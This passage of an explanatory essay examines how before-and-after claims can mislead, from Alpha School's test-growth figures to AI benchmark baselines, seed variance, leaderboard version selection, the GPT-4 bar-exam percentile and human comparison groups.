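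A weak intake can reconcile the growth claim with low proficiency only up to a point. Jacobs notes that Unbound's website advertises learning 2.8 times as fast as the national average on MAP tests. If that figure describes Unbound's own pupils, its fifth graders would gain about 17 points more in maths than they would with ordinary growth, or 1.0 standard deviation of national scores. If scores follow a bell curve with the usual spread, a group that ended with 10 percent proficient would have had only about 1 percent proficient after ordinary growth. That would be an extraordinarily weak intake in a state where 34 percent of pupils are proficient. The 2.8 figure more probably describes other pupils, or only some of Unbound's.

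Meyer calls the school a quasi-experiment and concludes that it is much easier to select successful pupils than to produce them. But Unbound differs from Alpha in more than admission, because its pupils learn online, without guides and classmates around them in person. Its poor results, like those of the home-school pilot, may mainly show that the software works badly without the rest of the school. That would still be a serious problem for the company, which hopes to teach a billion children.

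### Texas Preparatory School

Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter school, was already facing closure over low scores and failed financial audits when Alpha began working with it. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica report that an Alpha leader told state officials in May 2025 that most pupils had previously failed the state's tests and that 50 to 60 percent were now passing.

The state's published results were different. The share of pupils who reached "approaches grade level", the lowest passing category, rose from 19 to 21 percent, but the share at grade level or better fell from 10 percent to zero. Several education experts who reviewed the results for the journalists thought pupils may have done worse than before.

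During the partnership, the state decided to close the school but let it finish the year. A school in that position may lose staff and pupils, so its scores are weak evidence about how the method would work elsewhere. The scores still contradict what the Alpha leader told the officials, unless the leader was describing a different test or only some of the pupils.

### Brownsville

The white paper's evidence that the method works for children from low-income families comes from Alpha's second campus, which opened in 2022 in Brownsville, a poor city on the Mexican border. The charts show second-graders rising from the 31st percentile in winter 2023 to the 71st in reading and the 84th in maths a year later. It's unclear whether these are the same children, since pupils in second grade one winter should be in third grade the next. An Alpha leader later told Texas officials that pupils in several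 grades had gone from 30 to 80 percent mastery. But the published improvement is for second-graders only, as the education researcher Jennifer Steele pointed out to the Tribune. Percentiles also don't measure how much of the material a child has mastered.

It is also uncertain whether the pupils were poor. The white paper relies on the school district's poverty. But according to the review on Astral Codex Ten, Alpha opened the campus because someone at SpaceX, which has a launch site nearby, wanted a school for its employees' children. Other local families could enrol, and tuition was $10,000 a year. The review also reports that incoming pupils were more than a year behind national standards and passed the national average within nine months. If good records supported this, it would be some of Alpha's best evidence, because those children did not start near the top.

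Such records would have to include the pupils who left. *What if I told you this school had no teachers?* (Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, 2026) reports that about half a dozen families raised concerns in 2023–24 about the teaching and the stress on their children. One mother withdrew her two daughters. The Tribune cites similar reports of families who left after their children fell behind or became anxious, and says Alpha vehemently denies them. If children who were falling behind left, the average of those who remained would rise, as it did in Programme B.

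### What Alpha could claim now, and what it could release

Alpha could defend this sentence today: "In 2024–25, our pupils up to grade 8 who took both tests gained about 1.7 times as much in maths and 1.5 times as much in reading as NWEA projected from their starting scores, using its 2020 norms." Alpha would also need to say that these pupils mostly started well above average and that nobody knows how much they would have gained elsewhere. The published figures don't support 2.6 as an average for these grades.

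An anonymous file with one row for every pupil who ever enrolled would answer most of the remaining questions about the multiples. The file should list each pupil's campus, grade, dates of entry and departure, and every MAP score with its date and test version. Outsiders could then see who left, recalculate growth on one edition of the norms, and report Brownsville's results separately. Because its grades are small, Alpha might have to release the file only to researchers who agree to protect the children's privacy.

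Many American schools use MAP, so the same file could help to separate the school's effect from that of its families if it included scores from pupils' previous schools. A child who grew at 1.6 times the usual rate before joining Alpha and at 1.7 times afterwards has gained little from the move. If most children went from 1.0 to 1.7, selection would be a much weaker explanation, although some families may change schools just when a child becomes more ambitious.

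Admission by lottery would be better still. Where a campus has more suitable applicants than places, Alpha could draw names at random and pay for the unsuccessful applicants to take the same tests at their other schools. For less selected pupils, the quickest step would be to publish Unbound's scores from its first autumn, if it tested pupils then. Larger samples are also becoming available. Arshad reports that 2,600 public school pupils now use Alpha's software, and Scientific American mentions trials at two schools in Houston and one in Springfield, Massachusetts. If the organisers choose at random which classes start first and report results for every pupil enrolled on the first day, those trials could measure the effect on children whose parents never applied to Alpha.

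## Before-and-after claims about AI capabilities

AI researchers make before-and-after claims when they report that a training method raised a model's score on a test (a benchmark). The baseline is the model's score before that training.

A stored model is a large file of numbers that stays the same until somebody retrains it. Researchers who doubt a baseline can usually run the old model again, next to the new one, on the same questions and with the same marking program. No school can do that with last autumn's pupils. This removes some of the problems that affect school results, but not others:

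| Problem in schools | Does it affect models? |
|---|---|
| Growth with age, and outside events | No, as long as nobody changes the stored model |
| Practice from sitting the first test | No, because the stored model keeps no memory of it, but its training data may contain the questions |
| Loss of test-takers | No, but the marking program may count answers it cannot read as wrong |
| Changed test conditions | Yes, and they can move a score as much as the training does |
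| Regression to the mean | Yes, if researchers pick questions the old model got wrong or keep the best of several runs |
| Choice of the most flattering result | Yes, because extra runs and benchmarks are cheap |
| No comparison group | Partly: nobody has to rule out natural growth, but almost any training may teach a model the test's format |

Elicitation means the test conditions (prompts, tools, settings and rules for reading answers) that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation of the old model lowers its score and so inflates the gain, just as a noisy room during the autumn test would inflate a class's gain.

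### Seven papers and their baselines

In 2025 several groups reported that models became much better at maths after training that gave them almost no useful information. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions, a program rewards some of the answers, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small, openly available maths model. Before this training, it scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

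Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind the same year. They compared each reported baseline with the model maker's own figures or with the standardized test results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was so far below these figures that readers couldn't tell what the training had added. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured baseline.

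The table shows four results on MATH-500, the first three from Shao and colleagues. The fourth comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a smaller version of the model on a single question.

| Training | Reported before | Reported after | Standardized baseline | Claimed gain | Gain over standardized baseline |
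|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, reward for any readable answer | 49.4 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| 7B model, random reward | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B model, reward for correct answers | 49.4 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 1.5B model, one training question | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the work by Shao and colleagues, makes a similar rough adjustment, which leaves a gain of about 5 points for random rewards and 15 for correct ones.

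The last column has a weakness, because different groups tested the old and new models. If the standardized conditions would also have raised the trained model's score, the column understates the gain. Testing both models under both sets of conditions would show whether it does, but Chandak and colleagues relied on published scores.

Shao and colleagues, using their own marking program, found that the untrained 7B model scored 49.4 percent with its maker's default prompt, 55.8 with a prompt that only introduced a maths problem, and 61.6 with the prompt from *A Sober Look*. Most of the gap between 49.4 and 64.3 therefore seems to come from the prompt. The untrained model did best, at 68.8 percent, when the prompt was meaningless Latin placeholder text. That is only 2 points below its score after training with random rewards.

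Better formatting explains little of this jump, since the share of readable answers rose only from 78.9 to 84.1 percent. The benefit of the Latin was hard to predict, and Shao and colleagues found that randomly picked prompts do not always help.

They also trained the model with each prompt. With three of the ordinary prompts, scores were up to 14 points apart before training but similar afterward. If the final score is about 78 each time, the same training appears to add 29 points to the lowest starting score and 15 to the highest.

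### Replies and corrections

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that differences in prompts make baselines from different papers hard to compare, but maintains that the team's results hold across several prompts. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still gives the gains as 21.4 and 29.1 points. Still, the team and its critics both think that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. The critics add that a better prompt might bring out many of these abilities without any training.

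Wang and colleagues had tested the formatting explanation themselves, in an appendix. They trained the 1.5B model on the same single question in two ways. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 percent to 65.4 percent when they rewarded any answer the marking program could read, and to 72.8 percent when they rewarded only correct answers. The first version works like a comparison group, since it received everything except information about which answers were right. By this comparison, that information added 7.4 points, and most of the rise came from learning to finish with a readable answer.

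Wang and colleagues asked a second AI model to look for the right answer anywhere in the untrained model's response. It found one in 35.8 percent of cases, almost the same as the official 36.0, so the marking program was not overlooking correct answers in the wrong format. The untrained model often failed to reach an answer, and about 40 percent of its responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition. Elicitation could fix much of this too. When the researchers put the training question and a worked answer into the prompt of the untrained 7B model, its score rose from 51.0 to 75.4 percent, compared with 79.2 after training.

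The bad baseline casts more doubt on the size of the gain than on the claim in the paper's title. Training on one question and training on 1,209 questions both gave 73.6 percent, and a comparison between two trained models doesn't depend on the baseline. The result is less surprising, though, if both models mainly learned to finish their answers.

In the third case, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being confident in their answers. Their results table gives a credible baseline of 83.4 percent on MATH-500 for the 7B maths model already trained to follow instructions, close to the 82.9 percent in the standardized tests. The confidence reward raised the score to 88.2 percent, but a reward for the right format alone raised it to 87.3 percent. The paper's text still gives the maths models an initial score of zero or near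 zero, perhaps a leftover from an earlier evaluation.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model on its test questions, without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with separate training questions. There the confidence reward raised a general-purpose 7B model from 90.6 to 91.1 percent, and the format reward raised it to 91.3. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, gained 11 points from the confidence reward and only 1 from the format reward, so the method may do more than teach formatting in some models.

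### Why one run on thirty questions proves little

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. AIME 2024, a popular benchmark from an American school competition, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed (the number that starts the random choices), scores on this test varied by up to 15 points.

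Ten runs of R1-Distill, a 1.5B model, averaged 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two runs would typically differ by 6.8 points (4.8 × √2) with no training in between. A researcher who kept the best of ten runs would on average report about 36 percent.

Averaging over ten runs makes real differences visible. DeepScaleR, a model that other researchers made from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0 with a standard deviation of 6.6. The standard error of the difference is

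√(4.8²/10 + 6.6²/10) ≈ 2.6

so the gain is 8.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 13. Open-RS3, another model made from R1-Distill, gained 1.0 point with an interval of about −3 to 5. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks.

These intervals account for random variation between runs, but not for the choice of questions. A different set of thirty questions might change the result, however many times the models are run. LIMR, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points above its baseline on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such patterns as a sign of overfitting, meaning that researchers have tuned their methods to a familiar test. The model's original training data may also have included questions from the older test.

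Scores also vary with the settings used. Changing the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each word, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, and a short length limit cut some answers off before the end. Wang and colleagues found that their untrained 1.5B model scored 36.0 percent on MATH-500 when the computer stored numbers in one format and 39.6 percent when it used another.

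Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times, and finding the best temperature for each model and keeping it for all tests. This differs from the rule for schools, where everyone takes the test under the same conditions. Identical settings are easier to check, but they can favour whichever model they suit. A report avoids this problem if it gives results under both identical settings and settings chosen for each model.

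Some gains are too large to be explained by any plausible error in the baseline. Under the standardized conditions, Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following version scored 12.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 7.3 percent on AIME 2025. OpenThinker2, a model of the same size that had also learned from larger models' worked solutions, scored 53.0 and 41.0 percent.

### Bugs that weakened the comparison method

Many AI papers compare a new training method with an older one instead of with the untrained model. Researchers also call the older method a baseline, but it serves as a comparison group. Researchers can also measure it badly, and retesting a saved model doesn't help if a fault in the training software made the model weak.

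Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two such faults. In the older method, a model first learns to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then goes through reinforcement learning (RL). Several groups had reported better results from mixing the two stages. But they had used faulty software for the SFT stage of their comparison models, while the software for the mixed methods did not have the main fault.

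The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. To save memory, such programs split each batch of examples into smaller pieces, work out a correction to the model from each piece, and add the corrections up. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed used only the correction from the first piece and gave no warning. The bug had been there since September 2024.

The second bug gave short pieces too much weight because the software averaged the pieces' average errors without accounting for their lengths. Suppose one piece has 100 words with an average error of 1.0 and another has 900 words with an average error of 2.0. The average error per word is 1.9, but the software got 1.5.

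Limozin and colleagues repaired the bugs one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Software for the imitation stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Dropped corrections repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| A separate program without either bug | 53.8 |

With correct software, the older two-stage method averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method, SRFT. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the two-stage method scored 43.7 and the best mixed method scored 21.5. SRFT still led by 2.6 points on three tests of science and general knowledge.

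SRFT's comparison model, trained only by imitation, had badly chosen settings rather than bugs. Better settings raised its score from 48.3 to 53.8 and cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1. Developers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the one they want to beat, so this kind of error tends to favour the new method.

Most of the mixed methods' scores in this comparison come from their developers' own papers, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the gaps. Limozin and colleagues reran two of the methods once each, and one of them, LUFFY, averaged 46.3 instead of its published 50.1. The experiment with the repaired software is stronger evidence because only the bugs changed. Several papers can agree and all be wrong because many groups had used the same software or copied the same weak comparison scores.

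### When random rewards help

A bad baseline explains part of the surprising results, but perhaps not all of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, proposed that weak or random rewards work only when a model is already good at the task. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. If c of a model's n answers are correct, the estimate for that question is

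pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model with 2 correct answers out of 8 has a pass@1 of 0.25 but a pass@4 of 0.79, so it can often solve the problem even though it usually doesn't.

Wu and colleagues then trained two models on maths and on logic puzzles with different rewards:

| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Reward for format only |
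|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "operation" puzzles | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH reasoning tasks | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "operation" puzzles | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every case. Random rewards helped in the combinations where pass@k was high from the start (Qwen with maths, and both models with the "operation" puzzles) and did harm in the others.

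The puzzles also help test a rival explanation, contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions in its original training. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21 percent word for word, and Llama completed 4 percent. Neither model could complete any of the "operation" puzzles, yet random rewards still raised their scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination isn't necessary for the effect.

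Their maths result has the same flaw that Chandak and colleagues found elsewhere. In the standardized tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6 percent on MATH-500, higher than the 57.5 percent it reached here after training with random rewards. Llama's gain on the puzzles was almost the same with random rewards as with the format reward, so it too may have learned only to present its answers properly. Qwen's gain on the puzzles is harder to explain this way, because random rewards added 26 points and the format reward only 10.

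Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey from October, lists three explanations: contamination, the strength of the model, and a rule in the training algorithm that can favour behaviour the model already shows. It calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changing the prompt can substantially shift the baseline of Qwen's maths models. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Tests of a new training method should therefore include models from more than one family and a benchmark newer than those models.

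### Choosing the best of 27 versions

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The study covered 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers.

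They found that the site let a few developers test many versions in private and then choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level, while a developer with only one entry will on average get an accurate score.

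If the site scored the winning version again using only new votes, this false gain would disappear through regression to the mean. But the versions may also differ in quality, in which case a developer who picks the best one has found a better model, at least by the tastes of the site's voters. Singh and colleagues add that there is no guarantee that customers can use the version on the leaderboard.

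They also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. That gain may overstate the advantage on the leaderboard itself, where the questions keep changing.

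The site's operators replied that every developer may submit models for testing, and that it is not unfair to the others if one chooses to submit more. That answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about publication, because readers who see one score still don't know whether it was the best of 27. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt that the site had shown its models to users too rarely. Their main proposals, which would also bind Cohere, are that the site permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many private versions each developer can test at once, for example to three.

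### Publish the result for each question

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that AI researchers should publish a model's result on every test question as well as the total. These question-level results are the equivalent of the movement table for pupils, and publishing them poses no risk to anyone's privacy.

Suppose an old model answers 320 of 500 questions correctly and a new one answers 350, a gain of 6 percentage points. The new model may have solved 40 questions that the old one missed and failed 10 that the old one solved, or it may have solved 90 and failed 60. If b is the number of newly solved questions, c the number newly failed and n the total, the standard error of the gain is

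√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 1.4 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so the 95 percent intervals are about 3 to 9 points and 1 to 11. A reader who had only the two totals would have to treat the results as unrelated, and the interval would be about 0 to 12. The formula assumes one answer per question. With repeated runs, researchers can average each model's results on each question and calculate the interval from the 500 differences.

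The full answers are even more useful, because readers can check whether the old model got the maths wrong or just failed to finish, re-mark both models' answers with a better program, and leave out questions that the model may have seen in training. If the seven papers had come with their models' full answers, Chandak and colleagues would not have had to guess what went wrong in each evaluation. They ask researchers to release the answers along with the trained models.

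Practice has improved in places. Hochlehnert and colleagues published their code, prompts and all model outputs, packaged so that others can rerun the tests with the same software. The Spurious Rewards team's post links to its code, trained models and training records. Wang and colleagues released their code, data and model, but such files could also fill a gap in their main results. They saved the model every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same six benchmarks they used to judge it. That choice can account for little of a 37-point gain on MATH-500, but it could easily decide which of two methods comes out ahead when their six-benchmark averages are 35.7 and 35.9.

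## Human comparison groups for AI scores

Developers often compare a model's score with people's scores as well as with an older model's. A human baseline is the set of scores that a described group of people got on the same test. It has the same role as the norm group behind a pupil's percentile, so calling a model "better than humans" is as vague as calling a pupil "above the national average".

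### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. Researchers from Stanford and the legal software company Casetext had run the test, and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) also put the score at the 90th percentile. The dispute over this figure shows how much a percentile depends on the norm group.

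The bar exam is marked out of 400, with half the points for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the 90th percentile it reported. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this figure matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

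Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. In the charts Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 scored at only about the 68th percentile of July candidates.

July candidates also include some repeaters, so Martínez estimated a percentile among first-time candidates alone. Their average was 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from the pass mark and the share who failed:

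standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

where z is the point on a standard bell curve below which that share lies. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35, so GPT-4 was (298 − 287.6) / 35, or 0.30, standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31 percent of first-time candidates score below that, which puts GPT-4 at (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or the 45th percentile of those who passed.

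| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, instead of the 45th, for the whole exam among those who passed, but in his tables the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

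His method combines a national average with a pass rate from New York, so the standard deviation could be wrong. This matters little for the main result, because any standard deviation from 30 to 40 would put GPT-4 between the 60th and 64th percentiles of first-time candidates, and between the 41st and 49th of those who passed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion that the 90th percentile was too high. Their other claim, that GPT-4 beat the average candidate, holds even against first-time candidates.

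In a talk quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommended comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates or, to compare it with lawyers, with those who passed. Either group is a better comparison than the February group, because few readers would guess that "test-takers" meant mostly people who had failed before.

The choice of comparison group also changes the size of a gain. OpenAI's figures showed a rise of 80 percentile points from the previous model, GPT-3.5. Among first-time candidates the rise was 60 points, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, and among those who passed it was 45 points, from zero to the 45th.

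The score of 298 is uncertain. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost exactly the original result, with 75.6 percent of answers correct. But a bare prompt lowered this to 70.9 percent, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5 percent. Among first-time candidates, those two results fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The mark for written work is even less certain. The original graders were lawyers without training in marking bar exams, and they did not report using an official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from people who had passed in Maryland, whose marks were unpublished.

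### Common faults in human baselines

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues called for more rigour and transparency in human baselines, and provided recommendations and a reporting checklist. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) cite that paper and call several faults in human baselines pervasive: researchers test too few people or whoever is easy to recruit, give people and models different sets of questions, and leave out margins of error.

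Small samples can make a comparison almost useless. Suppose five experts average 70 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average of all such experts runs from about 55 to 85. A model that scores 80 is above the average of these five experts, but it may be no better than the average of all such experts.

Comparing scores from different sets of questions causes a separate error. If the experts answer 50 of the 500 questions to save time, and those 50 happen to be easier than the rest, their average will be too high. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the experts with the model on the same 50 questions.

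A report should state how many people took the test, who they were, how the researchers recruited them and what help they were allowed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, also requires this. It is difficult to test people and models under the same conditions. Human candidates sit the bar exam without books, but Martínez points out that GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it was effectively taking an open-book exam.

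### Estimating how the whole world would score

Romero and colleagues want AI scores to show how rare an ability is among all living people. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so they use smaller groups' test results to estimate how such a sample would score.

The researchers start with published questions and the share of people who answered each one correctly. The sources include the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public collection of reasoning puzzles ICAR, and a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. They keep only questions that consist entirely of text.

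An AI model then uses published scoring guides to rate, from 0 to 5 or more, each question's demands on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. A maths word problem might rate high on quantitative reasoning and low on attention.

Next, a language model estimates what share of the world's population would answer correctly. Its prompt contains the question, a description of the people tested, their success rate and a description of the world population. The model is supposed to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. For example, if 40 percent of pupils in a school survey solved an equation, the model might estimate that 20 percent of the world's population could.

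Romero and colleagues turn this share, p, into a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the factor by which the share of successful people falls with each step up the scale. With B set at 10, a question that 20 percent of people could answer is at level 0.7, one that 1 percent could answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1 percent could answer is at level 3.

The last step is to find the right B for each ability. Romero and colleagues take the questions for which that ability is the highest-rated demand, average their estimated difficulty at each rated level, and fit a straight line to the averages. B is 10 to the power of the line's slope. B was about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, so one step up the attention scale excludes far more people than one step up the knowledge scale. After adjusting for such differences, they found that current models ranked higher against people in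 knowledge than in other abilities.

B was about 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning. By these estimates, people found the questions rated as demanding barely harder than the others, so the levels need revising before anyone uses them to rank models.

To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an error of 6.8 points.

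The predictions for TIMSS were much worse, with average errors of 12 to 16 points and correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models seem to have removed useful information on this test. The errors also grew with cultural distance, which is worrying for a method meant to cover the world. The models did well on ICAR, but that was a fairly easy prediction task because each subgroup was part of the total they had to predict.

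If researchers can make the estimates reliable, the method would let them place a new AI benchmark on the scales without recruiting anyone to take it.

### Educated adults and skilled testers

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose testing people directly. They want to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, which they divide into ten faculties: perception, generation of speech and other output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, planning and self-control, problem solving, and social understanding.

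Testers would give the AI system several private tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues set the age and education requirements because practical tasks require knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. The resulting profile would give the system's percentile on each faculty.

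The education requirement makes the comparison harder for the AI. Suppose that 30 percent of adults don't meet the requirement, and that a system outscores 80 percent of them and half of the adults who do meet it. The system is at the 50th percentile of the proposed sample but outscores 59 percent of all adults (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80).

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but well under half of people are above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be; the actual share is higher because they are related. A system that reaches the median on all ten is therefore more evenly capable than most people.

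Neither a world scale nor a sample of educated adults shows whether a model can do specialist work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, compares models with skilled people instead. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results from November 2026 and conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set.

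METR finds the horizon by timing people on each task and fitting a logistic curve to the models' successes and failures. Such a curve can take the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where t is the time people need, h is the horizon and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 12 hours and that s is 1. It then completes 75 percent of 4-hour tasks and 33 percent of 24-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be relied on for every shorter task.

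Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that an earlier version of the measure rested on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This is a serious problem for the horizon itself, because if the testers are twice as slow as experienced staff, every task seems twice as long and the horizon doubles. Slow testers affect the estimated pace of progress less, because they inflate the horizons of old and new models alike. They would distort it only if they were unusually slow at some task lengths and not others.

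Each of these groups suits a different question:

| Comparison group | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| First-time bar candidates | Would the model do well in an exam hall full of new law graduates? |
| Bar candidates who passed | How does its exam score compare with those of people who qualified as lawyers? |
| The world population (Romero and colleagues) | How rare is this ability among people? |
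| Adults with upper secondary education (Burnell and colleagues) | Can the system do what most educated adults can do? |
| Skilled testers (Kinniment and colleagues) | Can the model complete specialist tasks, and how long would a skilled person need for them? |

### Old models in new papers

A comparison with a careful human baseline can still mislead if the model is out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited how often this happens. They searched a large index of research for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 that mentioned language models. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law or education. Two people checked a sample of its work.

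The auditors measured each model with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available to the public when the researchers ran their tests. Of the 12,668 papers they could score, about 82 percent had tested only weaker models. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by about 4 points a year.

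The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18 percent of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

They also treated 1,897 papers that named only "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5. In the 189 cases they could check against the full text, this assumption exaggerated the gap 119 times and never understated it. Excluding every paper that identified its model so vaguely lowers the median to 7.49.

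Weak elicitation is harder to count because researchers rarely describe their settings. Among papers with readable full text, only 21 percent of those on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and fewer than 6 percent of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to tools. Some researchers may have used good settings without reporting them, so these figures don't measure how often elicitation was weak.

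The audit counts missing human baselines as part of a combined failure. A paper failed if it tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, had weak or undisclosed elicitation, and drew conclusions about "AI" in general without a human comparison. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, where the auditors expected a human comparison, 8.9 percent of papers (790 of 8,921) failed. The share without a human comparison is therefore at least 8.9 percent and could be much higher. On a looser definition, which required either a missing comparison or a general conclusion rather than both, 36.8 percent failed.

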